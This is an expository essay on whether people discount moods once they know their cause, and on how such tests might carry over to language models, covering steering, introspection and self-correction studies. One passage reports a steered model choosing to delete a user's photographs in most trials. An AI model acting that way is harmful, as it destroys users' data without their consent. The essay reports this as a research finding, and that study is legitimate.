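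### The room and the weather

In the first experiment, 61 undergraduates described a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail. In *Mood as Information* (2003), Schwarz and Clore recall that they needed something students could plausibly blame for either a good or a bad mood. It had to act slowly, because the mood would build up as the students wrote. They considered placebo pills and a story about ions in the air, then settled on a storage room in Clore's basement laboratory. The room was small, dark and soundproofed, with insulation stapled to the walls, and had originally been used for hearing experiments on monkeys.

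The students thought they were in a study of memory for sound. Some heard that earlier students had felt "depressed" and "kind of tense" in the room. Others heard that earlier students had felt "elated" and "kind of high", and a control group heard nothing about side effects. Everyone listened to short piano sequences. The researchers then asked them to fill the 25 minutes before a memory test by describing the event, supposedly to help develop another questionnaire, and answering general questions about their lives. The two kinds of event and three versions of the story about the room made six conditions, with only about ten students in each.

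Sad memories lowered life satisfaction less when students had heard that the room made people depressed, and more when they had heard that it made people elated. Among students who had described a happy event, what they had heard about the room made no reliable difference.

In the second experiment, the telephone survey, the researchers called 84 people using numbers from the student directory. The sunny days were the first two after a long gray spell, and the rainy days came several days into a new period of rain. The interviewer pretended to be calling from out of town. He or she asked some students about their lives right away, first asked others in passing, "By the way, how's the weather down there?", and told a third group that the study was about how the weather affects mood. Each combination of weather and introduction had about 14 students.

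*Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) reports that when the interviewer didn't mention the weather, students rated their lives 1.7 points higher on sunny days than on rainy ones, on a scale from 1 to 10. When the interviewer did mention it, the rainy-day ratings rose to about the sunny-day level, while the sunny-day ratings did not change reliably. Asking about the weather did not improve the students' mood, so it seems to have changed what they thought the mood was about.

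These are very small groups for such a claim. Simonsohn worked out from the published test statistics that life satisfaction had a standard deviation of about 1.69. If the groups were equal in size, the 1.7-point gap has a 95% interval from roughly 0.4 to 3.0. The evidence for discounting is even less precise, because it depends on a difference between two differences:

$$D = (\bar{S}_{\text{unmentioned}} - \bar{R}_{\text{unmentioned}}) - (\bar{S}_{\text{mentioned}} - \bar{R}_{\text{mentioned}})$$

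Here $\bar{S}$ and $\bar{R}$ are the average ratings on sunny and rainy days. If the gap disappeared completely when the interviewer mentioned the weather, and we combined both ways of mentioning it, $D$ would be 1.7, with an interval from about 0.1 to 3.3. The data would then be consistent with anything from almost no discounting to complete discounting.

The interviewers also knew the weather and, as Schwarz and Clore recall, thought people were "obviously" happier on sunny days. The walking-speed experiments showed that such expectations can affect results, so the interviewers' expectations may have widened the original gap. They are less likely to explain why the gap disappeared, because none of the interviewers had guessed why the weather came up in some calls.

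### Why a known cause weakens the evidence

The logic of discounting is easiest to see with probabilities. Let $B$ mean that someone's life is going badly, $G$ that it is going well, and $F$ that they feel low today. Then

$$\frac{P(B \mid F)}{P(G \mid F)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(F \mid B)}{P(F \mid G)}$$

The last fraction measures how strongly a low mood counts as evidence of a bad life. Suppose a person feels low on 60% of days when life is going badly and on 20% of days when it is going well. The fraction is 3, so the mood is fairly good evidence. In a week of constant rain, those figures might rise to 90% and 85%. The fraction would then be barely above 1, so the mood would be almost no evidence of how their life is going.

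The same equation explains why the sad memory had more effect in a room that supposedly made people elated. If the person would feel low there on 40% of bad days but only 5% of good ones, the fraction rises to 8. Feeling low despite something that should have cheered you up is stronger evidence that your life is going badly, an effect psychologists call augmentation.

People do not have to work this out consciously. Schwarz and Clore think that we treat any feeling or thought that comes to mind as relevant by default, and question it only when something in the situation draws our attention to another source. Source salience is how much attention has been drawn to the true cause.

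The result seemed to be evidence against Bower's view that mood works through associated memories. Describing a sad event brings to mind sad thoughts as well as a sad feeling, so Schwarz and Clore's experiment was as favorable as possible to a theory based on thoughts alone. But a remark about the room would not make the event less sad or harder to remember. If the memory itself lowered the students' ratings, it should have done so whatever they believed about the room.

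It is less clear why pointing out the source removed only the effect of bad moods. Schwarz and Clore first suggested that people usually feel mildly good, so a bad mood stands out and they look for an explanation. They expected this search to distract people from other tasks, but in a later experiment, sad people thought more carefully about persuasive arguments than happy people did. A simpler possibility is that the good moods had no effect to remove. Simonsohn points out that the telephone result came from unusually low ratings on rainy days, not unusually high ones on the first days of spring.

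### Misattributed arousal

The method came from older work on bodily arousal. In 1962, Schachter and Singer proposed that an emotion consists of arousal plus an interpretation of what caused it. They injected people with either saline or epinephrine (adrenaline), which can cause signs of arousal such as tremor and a faster heartbeat. They told some participants the real effects of the injection, gave others false information and told the rest nothing. Each participant then spent time with an actor who behaved cheerfully or angrily.

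*A Bayesian Drift-Diffusion Model of Schachter-Singer's Two Factor Theory of Emotion* (Ying, Michal and Zhang, 2024) gives the average emotion scores from people's reports. The score is a happiness rating minus an anger rating, so it runs from −4 (very angry) to 4 (very happy). Each group had 22 to 26 people.

| Injection and information | Cheerful actor | Angry actor |
|---|---|---|
| Epinephrine, real effects explained | 0.98 | 1.91 |
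| Epinephrine, false effects described | 1.78 | |
| Epinephrine, no information | 1.90 | 1.39 |
| Saline | 1.61 | 1.63 |

People with unexplained arousal seemed to take on more of the actor's mood than people who knew what the injection did. But with either actor, people given saline scored within 0.3 points of the uninformed epinephrine group, so the arousal may have contributed little. Even with the angry actor, the average participant in every group reported more happiness than anger.

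Attempts to repeat the experiment mostly failed. Marshall and Zimbardo found in 1979 that the actor's behavior had little influence. That year Maslach, who produced the arousal by hypnotic suggestion, found negative emotions in every group, including those with a cheerful actor. Erdmann and Janke gave people ephedrine by mouth in 1978, and their results fitted the theory for happiness and anger, but the extra arousal did not affect the anxiety of people expecting electric shocks.

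Experiments that gave people a false explanation for their arousal worked somewhat better. In 1969, Ross and colleagues exposed 40 people to a loud noise, then had them work on puzzles under threat of an electric shock. Participants told that the noise could cause symptoms of fear, such as tremor and palpitations, reported less fear than those told it could cause numbness or dizziness. The threat of a shock was a relevant cause of fear, yet the fear seems to have weakened when participants could blame the noise. Discounting depends on what people believe about the source, even if they are wrong.

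### Does the weather affect life satisfaction at all?

The telephone result has not held up in large surveys. Lucas and Lawless (2013), in *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, compared daily weather with the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans, surveyed over five years in all 50 states. Most weather conditions were unrelated to life satisfaction. They also found no stronger effects on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season, or different from the days before. Simonsohn describes an Australian study by Feddersen and colleagues that found essentially no effect in 90,000 observations.

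Not all studies agree. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad, in *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*, found a statistically significant effect in two major Canadian health surveys, after controlling for people's circumstances and the local and seasonal climate. The effect was stronger in women and in people with poor health. But even a very small effect can be statistically significant in a large survey, so this does not replicate the original result, in which the weather appeared to have an enormous effect. Simonsohn notes that the original 1.7-point gap is larger than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people whose spouse died.

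Defenders of the original study could reply that the surveys used ordinary days, or that respondents had answered many other questions first and might already have attributed their mood to something else. Simonsohn considers both objections. The second also applies to the original students, who had presumably spent hours talking and thinking about their lives before the telephone rang. Simonsohn also reports Schwarz's own reply, that the 1983 experiment was about misattributed mood, not weather or life satisfaction, and that the surveys did not measure mood.

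This reply is somewhat persuasive. Suppose the weather changes mood by $a$ standard deviations, and each standard deviation of mood changes life satisfaction by $b$. Weather then changes life satisfaction by $ab$. If $a$ is 0.05 and $b$ is 0.3, that is only 0.015 standard deviations, even though mood has a real influence. $a$ seems to be tiny. Tal Yarkoni's 2015 blog post *the mysterious inefficacy of weather* describes a study of 1,233 Germans that found very small associations between weather and negative mood and none between weather and positive mood. A second study of about 500 people found similarly negligible effects. So the surveys are strong evidence against the weather effect but weak evidence about the effects of moods from other causes.

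### Does mood affect life satisfaction?

Yap and colleagues (2017) tested the second link more directly. They ran nine direct and conceptual replications of experiments on mood and life satisfaction, with 118 to 401 people in each and 2,046 in total. Most found no significant effect, and the significant effects were much smaller than the earlier ones. An experiment with 200 people in two equal groups can estimate a difference to within about 0.28 standard deviations. So these samples were large enough to detect a difference of a full standard deviation, like the one in the telephone survey, but several could have missed a small one.

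Other kinds of self-report are not very sensitive to mood either. In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* (2021), researchers induced good and bad moods in most participants, then asked about their work, health and personality. The answers changed little or not at all, and a replication found the same. A few questions may have been more sensitive, including ones about job satisfaction and support from colleagues, but the researchers ran so many tests that some of those results could be due to chance.

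*Affect and satisfaction time dependency* (2024) repeatedly measured people's feelings and satisfaction in daily life and found that they were clearly related. This could be because people consult their current mood when they judge their lives. But a good day could also improve both, or people may tend to answer similar questions in similar ways.

These results don't show whether people stop using a mood once they know its cause. The weather surveys did not vary whether respondents were thinking about the weather, and a test of discounting also needs an initial effect for the reminder to remove. The failures mostly show that mood barely affects these judgments. They leave the 1983 evidence for discounting very thin, at 145 people across both experiments.

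The affect misattribution procedure is better evidence that a source can keep influencing people who know about it, since warning participants about the photographs did not reduce the effect. But the effect doesn't require a feeling, and participants had to answer very soon after each photograph, so these results don't show that people fail to discount a mood when they have time to think.

### Pointing out the source of an idea

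Experiments on concept priming suggest that an idea's influence often disappears once people recognize its source. If so, discounting cannot reliably distinguish a feeling from a primed idea, even if the 1983 results replicate perfectly.

Lombardi, Higgins and Bargh (1987) primed people with trait concepts and then had them interpret ambiguous behavior. People who did not remember the priming words tended to interpret the behavior in line with them, while people who did remember tended to show contrast, meaning their judgments moved away from the primed concepts. However, the two groups differed in memory as well as awareness, and the researchers did not assign who would remember.

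Martin (1986) let some people finish a priming task and interrupted others. After an interruption, judgments of a new person moved towards the primed concept, and after a completed task they moved away from it (contrast). In his explanation, which he called set/reset, an active concept first becomes part of a person's reaction to whatever they are judging ("set"). If they then decide that it belongs to the earlier task, they try to remove it ("reset") and may also remove some of their genuine reaction to the new person, which produces contrast.

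In the closest parallel to the question about the weather, Strack and colleagues (1993) reminded some participants of the priming task before asking them to judge someone. Those participants' judgments shifted away from the primed material, while the judgments of participants who got no reminder shifted towards it. Because the researchers chose who was reminded, a difference in memory between the groups is unlikely to explain the result.

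Schwarz and Clore accept this, and they cite all three experiments to argue that people avoid using a thought if they realize that it came to mind only because of the context. In their account, people treat feelings the same way, so if an effect disappears when its source is pointed out, that doesn't show whether a feeling or a thought produced it. In the mood-recall experiment, students who were told about the room may have distrusted any gloomy thought that occurred to them, including sad memories.

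These experiments deserve the same caution as other priming research of their time. The hostile-priming effect almost vanished in large replications, which leaves very little for awareness to remove or reverse. But doubts about concept priming do not make the inference from discounting sound, because a reminder can change an answer simply by warning people that it may be biased, whatever the bias is.

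### What might still tell them apart

One proposal is to look at where the judgment ends up. If discounting just gives a feeling less weight, the judgment should return to its baseline, which is what it would have been without the mood. If people subtract an estimated bias, it can go past the baseline. The two accounts are

$$J = T + wF \qquad \text{and} \qquad J = T + c - \hat{c}$$

$J$ is the final judgment and $T$ is the baseline. In the first equation, $F$ is the feeling and $w$ is its weight, which can fall to zero but not below. In the second, $c$ is the actual influence of the earlier material and $\hat{c}$ is the person's estimate of it. Contrast occurs when $\hat{c}$ is greater than $c$.

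This test is unreliable in practice. Someone who correctly estimates an idea's influence will return to the baseline, and someone who attributes too much of their mood to the rain could overcorrect. Moods can also produce contrast without any reminder. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes an experiment in which people sat in a pleasant or unpleasant room. The unpleasant room lowered their ratings of life in general but raised their satisfaction with their own housing. They may have compared their housing with the room, in which case the contrast came from thinking about the room rather than from their mood. An experiment also can't distinguish a complete correction from a partial one unless it measures the baseline in a neutral condition.

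Augmentation looks more promising. Simple priming predicts that telling people a room is elating will bring happier ideas to mind and so weaken the effect of a sad memory, but Schwarz and Clore found that it strengthened the effect. This is evidence against a passive spread of associations, but weaker evidence for a feeling, because people who correct for bias could produce the same result with ideas. Someone who believes the room makes everything seem rosier will adjust their judgment downward, whether the memory left them with a sad mood or sad thoughts.

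Comparing different kinds of judgment is more informative. A mood is reasonable evidence about whether life is going well or whether you like someone, but poor evidence about the population of a city. If people use mood as evidence, it should shift the first kind of judgment unless they are reminded of its source, and have little effect on the second kind with or without a reminder. If priming is responsible, the effect should depend instead on how close the judgment is in meaning to the material that induced the mood. A film about a house fire, for example, might raise estimates of deaths from fire but should have little effect on how much people like a stranger. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary the relevance of feelings and the closeness in meaning separately, and give the reminder to only half the participants.

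Changing what counts as success can also help separate the two explanations. Martin and colleagues asked people how well a sad story had succeeded in making them sad. Happy readers tended to conclude that it had failed, so they rated it lower. If happiness merely made favorable answers more accessible, they should have rated it higher. Schwarz and Clore interpret this as a change in the standard of judgment, with readers still taking their good mood as a sign that the story was enjoyable. But priming the concept of happiness might also make the story seem less sad, so the result isn't decisive.

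The design that best separates the possible explanations sets the experience of recalling something against the content recalled. In a 1991 experiment that Schwarz and Clore describe, people recalled either a few or many examples of their own assertive behavior. Recalling many should make people see themselves as more assertive, but it is also difficult, which suggests that there are few examples to find. People rated themselves as less assertive after recalling many examples than after recalling a few. When they could blame the difficulty on a distraction, they rated themselves as more assertive after recalling many. Being able to blame the distraction removed only the influence of the difficulty, and the recalled examples then determined the judgment. A general suspicion of everything that came to mind would have removed both influences.

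This shows only that an experience can affect a judgment separately from the thoughts that accompany it, because difficulty remembering is not an emotion. To apply the design to mood, an experimenter would need to induce a feeling that is opposite in tone to the content producing it, for example with a happy memory that makes someone sad because that part of their life is over. Suppose recalling the memory lowered people's ratings of their life satisfaction, but giving them another plausible explanation for the sadness raised those ratings above those of people who had recalled something neutral. The feeling and the memory would then have affected the ratings separately.

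## What would pointing out the source show in a language model?

No one seems to have published an experiment that tells a language model where an induced emotion came from and then measures the emotion's effect on an unrelated task. In the closest work, *The Good, the Bad, and the Hulk-like GPT*, Mozikov, Severin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play four games about sharing money and cooperating. The opening prompt assigned the model one of five emotions and either gave no cause for it, attributed it to the other player, or attributed it to an event unconnected with that player.

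The idea came from research on people. In the ultimatum game, people disgusted with their opponent offer a smaller share, but disgust from an outside cause doesn't lower offers and may raise them. *EAI*, by Mozikov, Severin and colleagues, used the same three kinds of prompt with more models, including Claude Opus, Llama 2 and Mixtral.

This design does not test discounting, which would require comparing the same emotion with and without a reminder of its source. Here the stated cause is part of what induces the emotion. Blaming the other player gives the model a reason to retaliate, and describing an outside event may make the emotion more vivid. All three prompts also tell the model what it feels, which amounts to asking it to play an angry or frightened player.

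A reminder can only remove an effect that exists, and many candidate tasks show none. Ho and colleagues found no average effect of emotion in their card game, and the assigned emotions mostly did not affect GPT-4's play in the games, although anger sometimes did. The moral judgments in *EAI* look more suitable because negative emotions shifted them in one direction for two Llama 2 models. These models tended to call any situation wrong, so they did worse on harmless scenarios and much better on wrongful ones.

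### Asking a model to disregard something

Researchers have more often tried to correct other biases, such as anchoring, the pull that a number has on a later estimate. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) put an expert's supposed answer in a hint, then tested several remedies, including an instruction to ignore the hint. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) also compared several remedies and found that none eliminated the bias, though having the model reason helped the most. These results suggest that models can't easily set aside something in their context. But an expert's hint looks relevant to the question, so a model has more reason to use it than to use a frightening story when choosing a gamble.

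An instruction to avoid an idea can also keep the idea active. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), Ramnauth and Scassellati told Llama-3.1-8B not to mention a concept and kept only the answers that didn't mention it. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, to estimate how strongly the concept was present. At the last token, the probe's score was up to 0.28 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) than for matched prompts that left the concept out. This gap peaked in the early layers and then shrank, whereas for prompts that simply mentioned the concept, the score stayed high into the later layers.

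The gap reached 0.63 when averaged over all the tokens, but that average includes the forbidden word itself. Scores also rose when the instruction described the concept without naming it, so repetition of the word can't be the whole explanation. On average, the model attended less to the forbidden concept than to one that the prompt simply mentioned, but a few attention heads in the middle layers attended more to the forbidden one.

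*Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) used 5,000 prompts containing negations to study when instructions not to mention something backfire. The strength and persistence of the effect varied between models. Some attention heads counteract it, including one in GPT-2 Small that lowers the probability of forbidden words.

A related problem arises when a model already has the answer and must write reasoning that leads to it. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) argues that telling the model not to reveal the answer makes its reasoning depend more on that answer, because the model has to keep checking for it. This explanation comes from human psychology and is only one interpretation of the results. The paper recommends giving the model a structure to follow instead.

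None of this shows how a reminder would affect a model after an emotional story. Ramnauth and Scassellati compared forbidding a concept with not mentioning it, but an emotional story already puts the concept in the context. It remains unclear whether mentioning it again would have any further effect.

Removing the emotional wording is a different correction from pointing it out. In *TEMPER* (2026), rewriting problems in emotional language lowered accuracy by about 3% to 5% on average, and rewriting them neutrally recovered part of the loss. In 30% of the failures, the emotional language distracted the model from key numbers, and this was the only type of failure specific to emotional wording. The emotion was part of the problem, so this isn't spillover. Deletion is still a useful comparison for any reminder, because an experimenter can remove a story entirely from a model's context, which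 isn't possible with a person's memory of a film.

### Why a weaker effect would be ambiguous

Suppose a frightening story makes a model more cautious with money, and the effect shrinks when the prompt points out that the story was frightening. In a person, affect-as-information would explain the smaller effect as discounting of the feeling, although people also correct for primed ideas. There are at least three more reasons to doubt that explanation in a language model.

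Developers train assistants to infer what a user wants from limited hints. A user who mentions the story just before an unrelated question probably doesn't want it to affect the answer, so the model may answer more neutrally to comply with that implied request. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Compliance can also strengthen spillover, as in the gambling study by Tak and colleagues, where a request to show fear led the model to decline a good gamble.

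Mentioning the story also puts its theme back into the context, right before the answer. This could strengthen the effect, as making an emotion explicit does in people according to *Outraged AI* (2025). That increase could hide real discounting, and the experiment would then show no change. Mentioning the story could also weaken the effect, either because the model suppresses words related to it or because the word "story" marks it as fiction and separates it from the real decision.

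Finally, a model may imitate how people correct themselves. Its training text contains many narrators who realize they are upset and decide to think again. A model that imitates them will produce the pattern that Schwarz and Clore reported, without having any feeling to discount.

### A version of the test

A better experiment would mention the source without asking for a correction, much as the telephone interviewer asked about the weather. Each text would come with one of four endings:

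- **No note.** The task follows immediately.
- **True source.** "The passage above is a frightening story about a fire."
- **Irrelevant feature.** "The passage above is a past-tense text in short paragraphs."
- **False source.** "This prompt's formatting tends to make language models more cautious."

The same notes would follow a neutral text and a concept-only prime, such as dictionary entries for fear and danger. Only the wording of the true-source note would change to fit each text, for example "The passage above is a list of words about fear" for the prime. This note would repeat the concept of fear after both the prime and the story, so repetition alone should affect the two similarly.

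The table shows invented results for a choice between a sure sum and a gamble. Each number is a margin, the log-probability of the sure sum minus that of the gamble, so a higher number means more caution. A margin of 0 means the two are equally likely. If they are the only options, a margin of 1.0 means the model takes the sure sum about 73% of the time.

| Note (invented data) | Neutral text | Fear concepts only | Frightening story |
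|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Irrelevant feature | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| True source | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| False source | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Pointing out the true source lowers the margin after the story from 1.0 to 0.5. But even the irrelevant note lowers every margin by 0.1, so adding any sentence seems to have a small effect. To allow for this, we compare the spillover after the irrelevant note with the spillover after the true-source note:

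$$R_{\text{story}} = (0.9 - 0.1) - (0.5 - 0.1) = 0.4$$

Each bracket is a difference between the story and the neutral text, and $R$ is the difference between those differences. Pointing out the source has removed half of the story's spillover of 0.8. For the concept-only prime,

$$R_{\text{concept}} = (0.5 - 0.1) - (0.5 - 0.1) = 0$$

so the note has removed nothing. The effect of the reminder is therefore 0.4 larger after the story than after the concepts alone.

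If the true-source note had also halved the spillover from the fear concepts, the model might be correcting for anything the note mentions. If the margin after the story had instead risen, to 1.3 for instance, that would suggest that mentioning the fear again had strengthened it.

The false source helps because it doesn't mention the story. Like people who blame their fear on a noise, a model may discount an emotion for the wrong reason. A model that merely complies should correct for the formatting's supposed effect even after the neutral text, where there is nothing to discount, so its margin there would fall well below 0.1. In the invented data, the false source reduces the story's spillover from 0.8 to 0.5 and leaves the other two columns unchanged, which fits discounting better than a blanket correction.

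Even this pattern would not prove that the model was in an affective state. A model could infer that a frightening story is more likely to bias a decision than a list of definitions, and so correct its answer only after the story. Schulz and Scheuber's check, which asks other models to predict the results, would be useful here too.

The comparison also needs precise data. If each average in the table had an independent standard error of 0.05, $R$ would have a standard error of 0.10. The difference between the two values of $R$ would also have a standard error of 0.10, because both subtract the same neutral-text averages, and these cancel out. A difference of 0.4 would then be clear, but a difference of 0.1 would not. It would help to use the same stories and tasks in every condition and to word each note in several ways, since a single sentence could have an effect of its own.

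### Does the model have access to the state?

To discount a feeling, a system has to detect the feeling or know about something that could have caused it. Emilio Ferrara's *All Quiet on the Neural Front* tests whether models can report an internal state when the prompt doesn't reveal its cause. Ferrara steered models with vectors for pain, sadness and fear while they did neutral tasks, then asked in a new turn whether anything had changed and, if so, what. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials in which it was steered. Half of these trials used a version that other researchers had trained not to deny having feelings, so the usual denial can't fully explain the result.

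In those trials, the models were not steered while answering, although their stored results for the earlier text still reflected the steering. Ferrara therefore also ran trials with the steering left on during the question. At about the strength used in earlier research on the pain vector, no version of any model named pain in more than 1.9% of reports. At a much higher strength, Qwen2.5-7B often stopped answering properly and wrote that it was worthless and a fraud. It wrote much the same when asked about the tone of a neutral passage about a kitchen table, so these statements were not reports about itself.

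Unsteered models often recognized the emotion in steered answers. Ferrara showed them answers written under the strongest steering and asked them to judge the tone as if someone else had written the text. They identified pain in 15% to 79% of the pain-steered answers and fear in 62% to 78% of the fear-steered ones, depending on the model. They also often mistook pain for sadness. When Ferrara asked models about their own state and gave them only the steered answer to go on, they named pain in just 5 of 1,800 trials. A model can thus fail to report an emotion in itself that it might recognize if the same text were presented as someone else's.

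The activations still contained the information. Just before the model answered, a linear probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. A small trained addition to the model could also report the injected state correctly on every new task, but it mostly failed to name states absent from its training. *Steering Awareness* (2025) likewise reports that training can make small models detect steering reliably, whereas detection was unreliable in an earlier test of Claude models without such training.

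The unreported state also affected behavior. Qwen2.5-32B was offered one button that deleted a user's photographs and another that turned on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under the pain vector and 16% to 29% under the sadness vector. In another test, Berg and Kaiser told a model about an unexplained "adjustment", and it removed negative steering on about 35% of turns, sometimes while denying having inner experiences. A model may therefore respond to a state that it does not report, although the model in the second test could also have reacted to its own steered writing.

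These findings do not rule out that a model could discount the influence of a frightening story, because the story is in its context and it can reason about the likely effect. That reasoning does not require access to its own state. If a reminder of the story reduced the spillover, we would learn that the model could correct for a known influence, but not whether it had noticed a feeling.

### Correction without a reminder

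Some models correct themselves without being told about the source. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain topics such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B, steered towards body positions, began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation of probability. The steering stayed on throughout, and the new answer still included a stray reference to optics.

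The model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%, and there were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering. The method counted only explicit restarts, so it would have missed a model that returned to the question without one.

Reading the off-topic text was enough to trigger a correction, so the model did not have to detect the steering in its own activations. McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of the off-topic answers and had the same model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% in the matching steered trials, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering.

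It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. While steering continued, the text's average relevance score was 8.7 with no preceding text, 30.4 after a passage of ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after the model corrected itself. On-topic context explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the particular wording of the correction or from some internal process that resists the steering.

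McKenzie and colleagues found that instructing a model to get back on track after going off topic raised the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%, but the proportion of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. They also trained a smaller model on examples of self-correction. It attempted more corrections, but its success rate did not rise. An experiment on emotional spillover should therefore measure the later choice itself, because a model that writes that it is setting its fear aside may still choose as cautiously as before.

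These experiments steered models towards concrete topics, which leave obvious signs in the text. If a model turns down a gamble after a frightening story, its answer looks ordinary and contains nothing off-topic to prompt a correction. A model may therefore be less likely to correct emotional spillover spontaneously, even if it often corrects other mistakes.

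## Does emotion change how a task is done, or only what comes to mind?

Researchers can test whether reminding people where an emotion came from removes its influence. They can also test whether the emotion changes processing style, which is how someone does a task, such as broadly or in detail, quickly or carefully, rather than the content of the answer. Suppose people who have just watched a sad film start matching geometric shapes by their small details. The shapes have no emotional content, and ideas of loss and grief don't favor one way of matching them over another. Semantic priming has trouble explaining this change, but a general state that affects how people think would explain it easily.

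### Scripts, stereotypes and shapes

The usual theory extends affect-as-information from judgments to ways of thinking. As *Affective Ingredients* (Gasper and Spencer, 2018) describes it, a happy mood signals that all is well, so people rely on their general knowledge. A sad mood signals a problem, so they look more closely at the details in front of them.

Bless and colleagues tested this in 1996 with scripts, which are general expectations about routines such as eating at a restaurant. Participants heard a story about a routine and later tried to recognize details from it. Happy participants were more likely to say they had heard details typical of the routine, including some that the story had left out.

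In a 1994 experiment by Bodenhausen and colleagues, people in a happy or neutral mood read about alleged misconduct and judged whether the accused was guilty. Half of them learned that the accused belonged to a group stereotypically associated with that misconduct. This made happy people more likely to see the accused as guilty but did not affect the judgments of people in a neutral mood. The result is hard to explain as priming by the mood's content, because a happy mood that only brought pleasant ideas to mind should have made judgments kinder.

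Gasper and Clore used tasks without social content in *Attending to the Big Picture* (2002). In one experiment, people tried to reproduce a drawing from memory, and those in sad moods were less likely to use a general idea of what it showed. In the other, participants saw figures such as a large triangle made of small squares and decided whether each looked more like a figure with the same overall shape or one with the same small parts. According to *Lost in the Forest, Stuck in the Trees*, sad participants matched by overall shape less often than happy or neutral ones.

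### Affect as feedback on thinking

In *The affective control of thought* (2014), Huntsinger, Isbell and Clore question whether each mood has a fixed style of thinking. They propose that affect works as feedback on whatever way of thinking is already active. Clore, Schiller and Shaked compare positive affect to a go signal and negative affect to a stop signal. On this account, happy people usually think broadly only because that is the usual default and their mood encourages them to keep doing it.

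The two theories differ in a way that an experiment can test. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a happy mood and $-1$ for a sad one, and let $d$ be $+1$ if a broad style is active, $-1$ if a detailed style is active and 0 if neither is. The shift towards broad thinking is then

$$\text{fixed styles: } km \qquad\qquad \text{feedback: } kmd$$

where $k$ is the strength of the effect. To test the theories, researchers first used a task to make a broad or detailed style more active, then compared moods. Gasper and Spencer report that the usual mood effects appeared after broad primes and reversed after detailed ones. When neither style was dominant, mood made no difference. *Positive Emotions*, a textbook chapter, reproduces results from a 2012 experiment in which people formed an impression of someone described as a librarian or a salesperson. The job influenced happy people's impressions in one condition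 and sad people's in the other.

Gasper and Spencer note the objection that a primed style may itself be a kind of prior knowledge about how to do a task. Happy people would then still be relying on what they know, and the prime would only have changed which knowledge they used. On either view, a positive or a negative state could make a language model work more carefully, depending on how it was already working. The direction of the change alone is therefore weak evidence in the dispute over language models.

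### How well the findings hold up

The evidence from studies of people is mixed. Gasper and Spencer list many studies in which happy moods increased the use of mental shortcuts, but also some failures to replicate. *Improving the neural mechanisms of cognition through the pursuit of happiness* describes an experiment in which people in a positive mood responded faster to small details when the task required it. In *Sex differences in the Kimchi-Palmer task revisited*, both positive and negative affect were associated with more matching by overall shape, which the researchers attribute to arousal. Other researchers argue that emotions narrow attention when they make people want to pursue something, as desire does, and broaden it when they don't, as with amusement.

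Even a reliable effect can be hard to interpret. In a common attention test, people identify a letter while ignoring the letters beside it. Happy people often find the neighboring letters more distracting. This could mean that their attention is broader, but Phaf (2015), in *Attention and positive affect*, argues that it may just switch between letters faster. Attention can also affect mood. In four studies reported in *Global Processing Makes People Happier Than Local Processing*, people who had to attend to overall shapes or scenes felt happier than those who had to attend to details.

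None of the classic findings seems to have had a multi-laboratory test like the one that undermined hostile priming. The feedback theory also rests on experiments that prime a style, and many other kinds of priming have replicated poorly. Unless researchers measure or set the active style independently, the theory can explain almost any result by assuming that a suitable style was active.

Style effects also seem to depend on what people think their feelings are about. In *Do you see what i see?* (2004), Gasper led some participants to see their feelings as irrelevant to the shape task. Gasper and Spencer cite this experiment among those in which mood effects disappear when feelings seem irrelevant. An affective state could therefore be present even if a test finds no style effect.

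### Mood and the card game in people

The Iowa Gambling Task can show care and exploration in both people and models without using emotional material. Players draw 100 cards from four decks. The two bad decks pay more per card but lose money over time because their penalties are larger, while the two good decks pay less per card but make money over time. The score for each block of 20 cards is the number drawn from good decks minus the number drawn from bad ones, so switching one choice from a bad deck to a good one adds 2 points.

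*In the winning mood* (de Vries, Holland and Witteman, 2008) predicts that mood matters most in the second block, when players seem to have a gut feeling about the decks that they can't yet explain. Happy people should trust that feeling, while sad people should hold back and analyze. In the first of three studies, the researchers measured 53 students' mood before they played, and happier students did better in the second block (r = 0.35).

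The other two studies induced a mood with a short clip from *The Muppet Show* or *Schindler's List*. In the second block, happy students outscored sad ones by 4.7 points with real cards and 5.3 points on a computer. These studies had only 52 and 32 participants, and based on the reported statistics, the 4.7-point difference could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 9.2 points. In the last block of the computer version, sad students unexpectedly outscored happy ones by about 7 points. When de Vries and colleagues pooled all three studies, scores were related to mood only in the second block.

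The experiments had no neutral group, so they can't show whether happiness helped or sadness hurt. The researchers also inferred reliance on gut feelings from the scores rather than measuring it. Theories of style can also support the opposite prediction. For example, Buelow, Okdie and Blaine (2013), in *Seeing the forest through the trees*, induced a negative mood in some of 194 students to test whether it would improve their play.

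### Anger and the card game in language models

Ho and colleagues adapted this design for four open models with roughly 4 to 20 billion parameters. Each model wrote an emotional scene of about 100 words, which the researchers presented as the model's own answer to "How are you feeling right now?" before the game began.

The models played as three kinds of agent, programs that call the model repeatedly to choose and act. The Query agent saw a list of all past outcomes before each choice. The ReAct agent wrote brief reasoning each time. The Reflexion agent kept rewriting a short note about its strategy, and it learned most like people. Each combination of model, agent and condition had 18 games, each with a different random seed, and the comparison games used the same seeds. The researchers also varied which decks were good, because the models strongly preferred certain deck letters on their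 first draw.

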